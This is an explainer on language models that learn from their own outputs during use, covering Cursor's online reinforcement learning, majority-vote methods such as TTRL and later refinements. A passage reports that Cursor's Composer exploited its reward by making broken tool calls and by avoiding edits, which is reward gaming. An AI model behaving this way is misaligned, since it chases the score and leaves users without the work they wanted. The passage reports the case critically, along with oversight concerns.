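# Language models trained on their own outputs at inference time: self-improvement, generalisation and drift

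## What it means for a model to learn from its own outputs while in use

Self-training at inference time means that a language model changes itself while people are using it, by training on its own answers, worked examples or edits. Inference time, which many papers call test time, is the period after its initial training when a model answers real inputs. Most language models learn nothing in this period, and the developer serves the same model to everyone until the next release. A few systems do keep learning, which raises the questions of whether the improvement carries over to problems the update didn't cover (generalisation) and whether unintended changes in ability or behaviour build up over many updates (drift).

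### Weights, samples and updates

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine what the function computes, and training adjusts them. The text the model is given at any moment, including the conversation so far, is its context. Context affects the model's output without changing its weights.

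The software writes an answer by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This process is called sampling. Because the draws are random, the same problem can produce different answers. A rollout is one complete answer sampled for a given problem.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller body of text. For each example, an algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust every weight to make the wanted text more probable, and takes a small step that way. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, compares this add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns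 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the original, and the model adds their product to the original matrix.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output, not a reference answer to copy. In the usual cycle for language models, as described in Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model generates completions, a separate reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights according to the scores. The model is therefore trained on text it generated itself.

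### The loop

Suppose a model is given a maths problem without the answer. It writes sixteen rollouts, and a rule turns them into a training signal, either by discarding those that fail a check or by giving each a score. An algorithm uses this signal to update the model's weights. The slightly changed model then writes rollouts for the next problem, and these are used to compute the next update.

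When a model trains on its own outputs, a bad example that gets a good score makes the model more likely to write similar ones, which go into the next round of training. This doesn't happen with a fixed collection of text, because training on a bad example doesn't add more like it to the collection.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually clear account of the arithmetic. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Suppose the editor should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gets this behaviour from three numbers: a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing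 the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will speak up above the threshold and stay silent below it, although nobody has told it what *p* is. (Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.)

The update itself follows from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

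∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) ].

θ stands for the weights, *s* for the state of the programmer's code, *a* for the model's action, π for the probability the model gave that action, *R* for the reward, and *J* for the average reward. The update makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward it earned, or less probable if the reward was negative. Since the probabilities must sum to one, making bad suggestions less probable makes the alternatives more probable, including making no suggestion.

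The formula holds only if the model produced the actions with its current weights. After an update, suggestions from the previous version no longer meet this condition, so Cursor has to serve the new version to users to collect new data. Jain says that rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Three ways of sorting the cases

Terms like "self-improving" cover systems that differ widely in what changes, where the learning signal comes from, and how long the change lasts. An intrinsic reward is a training score computed only from the model's own outputs or confidence. An external reward comes from something outside the model, such as a compiler, a proof checker, a user or a reference answer.

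| Question | Answer | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The weights | A code editor's model makes different suggestions after a morning of acceptances and rejections |
| | Stored memory | A chat assistant saves a note that a user is vegetarian and looks it up next week |
| | Only the context | A user corrects a misspelt name, and the model spells it properly until the conversation ends |
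| Where does the signal come from? | Inside the model (intrinsic) | A model works the same sum sixteen times and trains on the commonest result |
| | Outside the model (external) | A program that the model wrote fails to compile |
| How long does the change last? | One problem | A model practises on variants of one puzzle, answers it and returns to its original weights |
| | One benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) | A model carries its updates from question to question through one exam, then resets |
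| | Indefinitely | A writing assistant starts each day from the weights it ended with yesterday |

These answers can occur in any combination. Cursor's Tab changes its weights indefinitely, using an external signal. In the table's sum example, the weights change on an intrinsic signal, and the model trains on an answer that nobody has checked. An unchecked answer treated as correct for training is called a pseudo-label. From here on, the focus is on weight changes driven by the model's own outputs, with stored notes discussed mostly as a contrast. The two can overlap. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, combines a core model whose weights stay fixed with a small memory module whose weights change in real time whenever something surprising appears.

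Two neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with the loop. One is spending more computation on each answer: longer reasoning, more samples, a search over possible solutions. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this test-time scaling and separate it from test-time learning by asking whether the model's state has changed. A model that votes over a hundred samples and then forgets them has scaled. If it trains on the winner, it has learned, and the extra computation has paid for the training signal. (Niu and colleagues count prompts and external memory as part of the state, so their "learning" is broader than a change of weights. Test-time training, in the narrower sense used here, changes the weights, using the inputs the model has to answer.)

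Self-training before release is different from learning in use. Ordinary reinforcement learning already trains a model on its own rollouts, but it finishes before the model is released. Niu and colleagues draw the boundary by when the improvement becomes available. If it reaches users only through a separate offline pipeline, it counts as training. This works well for a laboratory that saves conversations for next year's model, but less well for a company that collects user data, computes an update and ships it the same afternoon. The company is also using a pipeline, and its updates seem to differ from a yearly release only in degree. Faster updates let the loop complete more rounds and leave people less time to examine each one.

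### From image recognition to language models

Test-time learning began with images. Niu and colleagues trace it to Sun and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a model could improve at inference time by updating itself on unlabelled test data. Their method addressed distribution shift, such as when a network trained on clean photographs has to classify foggy ones. The foggy photographs have no labels, so the training signal has to come from the images or from the network's own predictions.

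Later methods commonly minimised entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If a network gives a foggy photograph a 40% chance of being a cat, 35% a dog and 25% a fox, its prediction has high entropy. An update that lowers the entropy moves probability towards one label, usually the one already most likely, which here is cat. This helps if the network's most likely label is usually right, but when that label is wrong, the update makes the network more confident in its mistake. Other methods trained the network to give consistent answers to altered versions of one image, or to reconstruct parts of the input. Researchers also varied how much of the network they updated, from a few normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside the network) to small adapters to all the weights.

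Much of this work aimed at robustness, meaning the recovery of accuracy lost to fog or noise. Researchers had broader aims for language models, because a language model can attempt a problem many times and can write new problems for itself. When a problem has no label, agreement among many attempts can be used instead. In June 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues published SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more direct approach, posted on 16 November 2026 by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities. In it, a model with 27 billion weights edits some of them itself, with training tools switched off. Every session started again from the original weights, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

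Google Research has taken a different approach, in which the model learns on a schedule. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method that the company presented in October 2026. The method is a research result, not a product. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input and moves that information into newly unlocked long-term weights, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then generates synthetic samples, filters them and trains on those that remain. Google stresses in its post that the architecture is fixed and that the process follows rules written by people.

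### What deployed products do in late 2026

In nearly all products, the model's weights still do not change during use. Transformer explains that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on them, and when Claude, Anthropic's assistant, seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports on a March 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complain that deployed systems depend on teams of engineers to collect data and retrain them whenever conditions change. There is good reason for caution, because if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could teach the model to be racist and well-meaning users could gradually erode its original training.

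Cursor is the best-documented exception. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and according to Jain the model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28% higher. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one shows 79 and users accept 38.4% of them, so the number accepted is still about 30. On this reading, most of the gain comes from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers who dislike interruptions, and the reward encourages it, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

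In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates all the weights. The new version replaces the current one only if it passes an acceptance test, a set of tests that checks for significant regressions. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%.

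These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two also measure something close to the user reactions that the training rewards, so they show that the training loop changes what it targets but provide little evidence about other abilities.

Jackson and colleagues report two failures. Composer often has to call tools, and Cursor at first discarded every example in which the call was invalid. On a task where Composer would probably fail and receive a negative reward, a deliberately broken call received no reward or penalty, so training favoured broken calls. Tab learns to withhold suggestions for the same reason, but in Composer's case the effect was unintended. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it faced no penalty for code it had not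 written. The rate of editing fell steeply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

The post concludes optimistically that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, so each exploit turns into a bug report. That seems only half right, because an external reward protects the loop only to the extent that it reaches the training signal. In the case of the broken tool calls, the pipeline had discarded those examples, so the users' displeasure never affected training.

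In both Cursor systems, the training signal comes from users, and the company pools it into one model for everybody. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that the online-learning products that have shipped successfully all learn the same thing across millions of users, because one person's sessions contain too little data for gradient updates. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, though this plan is not yet evidence of deployment. Indefinite weight updates on a purely intrinsic reward, with no user or checker involved, appear to remain a laboratory practice.

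### How hard is continual learning?

Continual learning is the general ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing old ones, and researchers disagree sharply about how far off it is. In June 2025 Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. In the meantime, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described continual learning as probably "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The publication Transformer, which collected these statements, also cites Lambert, who considers continual learning a distraction and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from it without separate work.

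Researchers disagree about whether a model's weights need to change at all. Patel's June 2026 essay fairly presents the case against his own view. According to that case, the inefficiency of training matters little because training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions. The important thing is how quickly a model learns within a session, and that is improving. If an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience will one day fit in a model's context.

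Patel's reply starts with how much memory context requires. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of context, about 35 million times the 0.075 or so bits that training stored in its weights for each token it read. At that rate, a context of a million tokens takes 320 gigabytes. Newer designs compress this memory, so the figure is not a hard limit. But Patel thinks that having to compress what it learns into weights is itself useful to a model, because it then keeps general lessons instead of a transcript. He also cites Amodei's remark that models may degrade when they are used with longer contexts than they were trained on, though he admits that he may be reading too much into it.

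Patel also finds notes inadequate. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he imagines saxophone students who each play once, write down what they learned and hand the notes to the next beginner. He argues that no sequence of notes would let the hundredth student play well at the first attempt. The analogy is persuasive for skills that are hard to describe, but weaker for much office work, where what is missing is often a fact or a preference that a note can convey well.

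If the weights do have to change, the difficulty is learning from one week of one user's work. Patel favours on-policy self-distillation, in which a single model plays both teacher and student. The teacher has the whole session in its context, while the student attempts the task without it. Training reduces the gap between their token probabilities, commonly measured by KL divergence. The student gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end, and needs no outside judge. However, it also inherits the teacher's misunderstandings, and once it makes a mistake, the teacher is correcting text that it would never have written itself.

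Later statements still differ on how serious an obstacle continual learning is. In September, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what might still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, thought it unlikely that superintelligence would fail to arrive by then, but named unsolved continual learning as part of his default explanation if it did. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report of the same conversation, cites Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a model-training platform, as saying that models lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates, whether through fine-tuning on examples or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models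 Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, by contrast, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls such forgetting "totally curable". He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously.

Only Douglas's forecast has a date, and as of late 2026 it looks likely to be wrong if "satisfying" means a product that updates its weights to learn each user's work. Amodei's and Lambert's positions are easier to defend, since longer contexts and better notes may meet much of the need without changing the weights.

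Whether a model's weights change during use affects oversight as well as usefulness. Most proposals to regulate AI assume that a developer finishes a model, checks it and then releases it. Patel points out that a model whose weights change daily has no finished version to check, and he suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. He adds that current alignment techniques mostly try to make a model with fixed weights behave well. He says he knows of little research on how to guarantee good behaviour under constant updates, or on how to stop users from planting something malicious in a model that learns from all of them.

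## Training on the model's most common answer

When nobody can check a model's answers, the simplest substitute is to ask it the same question many times and trust the most common answer. Researchers had used such votes since 2022 to pick a final answer without changing the model's weights. In *TTRL* (April 2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues used the vote to train the model, a method they called test-time reinforcement learning. Later work on self-training at inference time usually builds on this method or competes with it.

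### How one round works

TTRL needs problems with definite final answers, such as numbers, but nobody has to supply the answers. For each problem:

1. The model writes 64 rollouts.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and counts how often each answer occurs.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winner often has far less than half of the votes.
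4. Each rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. An optimiser updates the weights, using 32 of the 64 rollouts to save computing time.

In symbols, if *ŷᵢ* is the answer in rollout *i* and *y* is the pseudo-label, the reward is

*R*(*ŷᵢ*, *y*) = 1 if *ŷᵢ* = *y*, and 0 otherwise.

Training then continues on other problems with the slightly changed model. Each later pass takes a new vote on the first problem, so its pseudo-label can change during training. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through their smallest benchmark, which has 30 problems. With 64 rollouts per problem on each pass, that comes to 153,600 attempts.

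The optimiser, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. It computes an advantage,

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *rᵢ* is the reward of rollout *i*. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If all the rollouts give the same answer, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. TTRL therefore learns only from problems on which the model's answers differ.

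### The first results

Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL separately on each of four benchmarks. AIME 2024 consists of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, AMC and MATH-500 are easier mathematics sets, and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science. They trained the model on the test questions without the answers, then scored it on the same questions. The score, pass@1, is the average accuracy of single sampled answers.

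| Model | AIME 2024, before → after (%) | MATH-500, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

The headline figure, a relative gain of 211%, comes from the first AIME result. That is about eight more problems solved out of 30, the largest gain on that benchmark. The same model's GPQA score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Mistral-Nemo, which could solve almost no AIME problems before training, did not improve on that benchmark.

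Because the model trained on the test questions, 40.2% isn't comparable with the score of a model that hasn't trained on them. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare TTRL with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions with the true answers supplied. On MATH-500 the two learning curves nearly coincide, which is impressive for a method with no answer key. The design suits a system whose only job is to answer a given batch of questions. This comparison doesn't test whether the improvement extends to other questions.

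When Zuo and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-weight model by always taking the most probable next token, its AIME score was 20.0% both before and after training. The gain in the table was measured on sampled answers, so on this benchmark training seems to have made the model more consistent without making its best guess more accurate. They also trained the same model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They attribute the difference to prior knowledge, because voting can only select from answers the model already produces.

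Other researchers have mostly reproduced the gains, but with more failures. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on five models and six benchmarks, and scored the final version of each model rather than the best one during training. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and the other three runs collapsed. The worst of the four falls was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for a model with 1.5 billion weights on a set of mathematics questions. A user without an answer key could not have directly observed this fall.

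### The "lucky hit" argument

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved a lot from training on AIME, even though the vote gave it the right pseudo-label for only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing label accuracy, the share of problems whose pseudo-label is the true answer, from reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward as they would from the true answer. Reward accuracy was 92% when label accuracy was 37%.

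They call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Suppose the true answer is 5, and ten rollouts give 7, 7, 7, 2, 4, 9, 11, 13, 5 and 6. The vote chooses 7, so the six other wrong answers still correctly get 0.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Reward from the truth | Same? |
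|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Six of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong. This proportion would be higher if the answers were more scattered. The untrained model's answers on AIME were very scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of the total on average.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that training on this problem helps. Only the three wrong 7s earn a reward. GRPO gives each 7 an advantage of about +1.53 and every other answer about −0.65, so it pushes down the probability of the correct 5 as strongly as that of 2 or 13. With the true answer as the label, the 5 would have received +3.0 and everything else about −0.33. The six other wrong answers correctly receive zero reward, which discourages them, but the correct 5 is treated the same way.

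Whenever a problem's pseudo-label is wrong, all the positive rewards go to wrong answers and no correct answer gets one. Reward accuracy can still be high because most of a weak model's answers are wrong, and 0 is the right reward for a wrong answer. A rule that gave every rollout 0 would be nearly as accurate, but the model would learn nothing from it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right about 13% of the time on AIME, so this rule would have a reward accuracy of about 87%. (The comparison is rough, because the 13% comes from a more cautious sampling setting than the one used in training.) Zuo and colleagues remark that, paradoxically, weaker models can receive more accurate rewards. Much of this is because weaker models give more wrong answers, for which 0 is the right reward.

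Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, checked which rewards were wrong during a TTRL run on MATH-500. Reward accuracy stayed near 94% throughout, starting at 94.67% and ending at 94.21%. In every stretch of training, most of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, including 82% of errors in the last stretch. Shen and colleagues also describe a case where most of the wrong answers agree. Of 32 rollouts, 18 share one wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer is rewarded because it is the most common, so only the last four rollouts get the right reward and reward accuracy is 12.5%.

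Nor does scatter make a wrong update gentle. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that if a fraction *f* of the rollouts earns the reward, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of

√((1 − *f*) / *f*).

The advantage is 0.33 at *f* = 0.9 and 2.24 at *f* = 0.166, the average on AIME. Each rollout that gives the most common answer is therefore reinforced much more strongly when that answer has a small share of the rollouts. Fewer rollouts receive this larger advantage, but the total, *f* times the advantage, is still higher (0.37 against 0.30).

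TTRL's success on AIME more likely comes from the 37% of problems (about 11 of the 30) with correct labels, where every reward is right. If the model had simply learned to give its initial most common answer every time, it would have scored about 37%, not far below the 40.2% it reached. Learning can also spread between problems, since practising a method on a correctly labelled problem may change the vote on a similar one. Wang and colleagues tracked this on MATH-500. After training, Llama-3.2-3B could solve about 90% of the problems that its first vote had got right, but could no longer solve the rest. It could also solve some that the vote had got wrong.

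Zuo and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning tolerates some error in its rewards and that the most accurate reward doesn't always train a model best. Both may be true, but tolerance is more plausible when errors are random and partly cancel out, whereas a model's voting errors are systematic. In an extreme case from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model trained on its own votes ended up answering "1" to almost every question.

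### Which errors more samples can cure

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a vote can pick the wrong answer. The first is bias in the majority, where the model's most probable answer is wrong. The second is sampling noise, where the most probable answer is right but another answer happens to be more common in the rollouts.

Their analysis assumes that each problem has only two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that a single rollout is correct and *m* the number of rollouts. Let *B* be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the chance that the vote disagrees with the more probable answer. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

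*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*, with *V* ≤ exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²).

As *m* grows, *V* shrinks towards zero, and *U* approaches *B*. More rollouts remove the sampling noise and leave the bias untouched. In practice this means that extra votes help on some problems and hurt on others:

| Chance that one rollout is correct | Vote of 5 is correct | Vote of 15 is correct | Vote of 65 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
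| 60% | 68% | 79% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 5% |

In the second row, the vote is correct only when the sample happens not to reflect the model's preference, which becomes rarer as the sample grows. Real problems usually have many possible answers, so the right one needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half. Even then, a larger sample helps only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. In the earlier example, the three 7s out of ten might be a fluke. A few hundred more rollouts would show whether they were, but not whether 7 is the right answer. You can't tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one by the votes alone, and Wang and colleagues conclude that majority bias generally can't be identified without outside information.

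In their experiment with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem, larger votes gave steadier pseudo-labels and steadier improvement on AMC, which agrees with the half of the analysis about noise. Yan and colleagues' results are consistent with the other half. They doubled both the vote, from 32 to 64 rollouts, and the number of rollouts used for each update. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with TTRL, then improved from 66.9% to 72.8% on MATH-500. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B deteriorated badly at both settings during training on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems.

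Wang and colleagues designed PC-Dr.DPO to limit the damage from noise, since they could not correct bias. It trains the model on pairs of rollouts, one with the winning answer and one with another answer, to make the first more probable relative to the second. When a vote is close, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the same order as the vote. These pairs require little change to the model, so an unreliable vote tends to affect it less. The method also saves a problem's rollouts the first time they all give the same answer. If a later vote chooses a different answer, the model trains on the saved rollouts instead. This protects earlier learning and raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it would also protect a unanimous mistake.

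Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO beats the best competing method in 18 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark and ties with it in six. In two of those ties, every method collapsed.

### Changing the vote

SCRL, a method from Yan and colleagues (March 2026), rewards an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. The three 7s out of ten would fail this test, so no answer would get a positive label. The 18 wrong answers out of 32 would pass, with 56% of the votes and a lead of 25 points. The test therefore protects the model from weak majorities, whether noise or bias produced them, but not from strong wrong ones.

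SCRL also penalises unlikely answers, on the principle that a wrong answer is easier to recognise than a right one. It penalises an answer if it has under 12.5% of the votes and the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it. The second condition is there because a correct answer can also be rare. In the earlier example, the single 5 has 10% of the votes, so it avoids the penalty only if the model was less uncertain than usual while writing it. There is some evidence for using this condition, since Qwen2.5-3B was, before training, less uncertain on average when it wrote correct solutions than when it wrote wrong ones.

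Yan and colleagues report that the penalties almost always fall on wrong answers. As with reward accuracy, this is partly because most rare answers are wrong. Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, is better evidence that the penalties help. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.9% before training, 2.6% with TTRL and 8.4% with SCRL, but only 1.2% when SCRL was run without the penalties. These are small differences on a small benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 16.8% with TTRL and 26.9% with SCRL. With twice as many rollouts, SCRL's lead over TTRL shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8, which would fit with part of its advantage coming from guarding against noise.

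A drawback of abstention is that the model gets no positive signal from the problems it skips. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. The model lacked the physics knowledge to answer consistently, and correct answers written in slightly different forms split the vote further.

Several other methods change how the votes arise or how they count:

- *Hi-TTRL* (2026) describes a method that looks at the agreement among the first few rollouts. If it is too weak or too strong, the method adds hints that make the remaining rollouts converge or diverge before the final vote.
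- Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, have the model reword each question and then pool the votes across the different versions. An answer that depends on a quirk of wording should lose support. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B reached 61.5%, against 54.0% with TTRL. However, the model sees the pseudo-label while it rewords the question, so a wrong label could influence the new versions.
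- Mehrish (2026), in *CoRE*, replaces the count with a graph that links rollouts by their answers, the similarity of their reasoning and the model's confidence. A tightly connected minority can then defeat a larger but looser group. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain over the untrained model was 21.7 points, against 20.4 for TTRL.

Mehrish's comparison suggests that a plain vote already provides most of the benefit available from agreement among the model's answers, at least on average. The gains over a plain vote are larger when the vote is close, up to 7.5 points.

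A vote also does harm when a problem has several correct answers, because it rewards one of them and discourages the rest. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles such as reconstructing a three-dimensional structure from limited evidence. After TTRL, Qwen3-8B found only 9% of the valid structures. In several of these tests, nearly all of a trained model's answers were valid, but it kept giving the same one. Zhang and colleagues had the model check each distinct answer by reasoning backwards from it to the evidence, and gave extra reward to rare answers that passed. This raised the share of valid structures found to 57%. On a set of mathematics problems with several solutions, their method also beat TTRL, by 44% to 34%, but the untrained model found more solutions than either trained model.

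### Bringing in outside evidence

All of these changes rely on the model's own outputs, so a mistake that the model makes consistently can remain. Correcting it takes evidence from another source. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) get this evidence by having a language model turn the reasoning in each rollout into Python code and run it. If the result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets extra votes. In the earlier example, if only the rollout that answered 5 passed and it counted as five votes, 5 would beat the three votes for 7.

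This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8%, and on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 74.6%. Liao and colleagues also found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder benchmarks, which fits the larger gain on AIME. The check is only partly independent of the rollout. Python does the arithmetic reliably, but if the rollout misreads the question, the code may repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong answer.

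Shen and colleagues train a second model to judge whether an answer is correct, using problems with human-supplied answers that are separate from the problems on which the main model trains. The judge's training emphasises popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones. During test-time training, the judge is frozen and checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common, and if it rejects both, no rollout gets a reward. With the 18 wrong and ten correct rollouts, a good judge would reject the 18 and reward the ten.

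On 92,160 rollouts from MATH-500, the judge cut the number of rewarded wrong answers by 73.1%, but it also withheld more rewards from correct ones. Accuracy after training was higher than with TTRL in all nine combinations of model, benchmark and judge that Shen and colleagues tried, though some gains were small, such as under one point for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. On AMC, a stronger judge raised Qwen3-1.7B's reward accuracy from 74.8% to 89.2% and its final accuracy from 56.1% to 59.4%, which closed 38.5% of the gap between TTRL and training with the true answers.

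## Models that write their own training examples or edit their own weights

Majority-voting methods train a model on its own answers to questions it has been given. In other methods, the model produces new material for the update, such as a practice question, a set of study notes or a program that changes the weights directly. This gives the model more control over what it learns. The amount of human input still varies widely between methods, and their names can be misleading about it.

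### Practising on a similar question

Test-time self-improvement (TT-SI) is a method for agents, meaning models that act by calling tools such as a calendar or a weather service. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, introduced it, and the peer-reviewed version, *TT-SI* (2026), adds further experiments. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo:

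1. The software computes how probable the model finds each available tool and rescales these numbers to sum to one. It then subtracts the second-highest from the highest. If the gap is at least 0.95, the model answers straight away.
2. If the gap is smaller, the model writes a similar request together with a tool call that should satisfy it, perhaps a request for the weekend's rainfall in Lima.
3. A program discards any call that it can't parse, or that has missing fields or values of the wrong type. Among the remaining candidates, the most common function becomes the pseudo-label.
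4. An optimiser fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the new example.
5. The adapted model answers the question about Oslo, and the software restores the original weights.

The model gets no feedback on whether its invented call is right. The program in step 3 checks only the form, so it would accept a well-formed call to the wrong tool. The weights return to their starting values after every request, so an example, good or bad, can affect only one answer.

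Acikgoz and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on four sets of tool-use tasks. They trained it on one invented example for each request it was uncertain about, and also tried examples written by gpt-5-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Benchmark | No training | Vote of five, no training | Trained on its own example | Trained on gpt-5-mini's example |
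|---|---|---|---|---|
| NexusRaven | 44.0 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 52.5 |
| SealTool | 66.7 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| API-Bank | 70.1 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| ToolAlpaca | 37.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
| Average | 54.7 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Training the model on its own examples gains 5.48 points on average. Voting over five answers gains 3.39 points without changing the weights. The gains from the two methods overlap only partly, since voting over five answers from the adapted model reaches 61.9%.

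Examples written by the stronger model improve accuracy by less than one point on average over the model's own, and do slightly worse on ToolAlpaca. This suggests that the main benefit doesn't come from seeing a correct solution, since the stronger model's examples should then have helped more. The example may mostly remind the model what a well-formed call looks like for this kind of request. But a reminder alone doesn't seem to be enough, because showing the example in the context would then work about as well as training on it. On SealTool, showing it in the context raised accuracy by only two points, to 68.4%.

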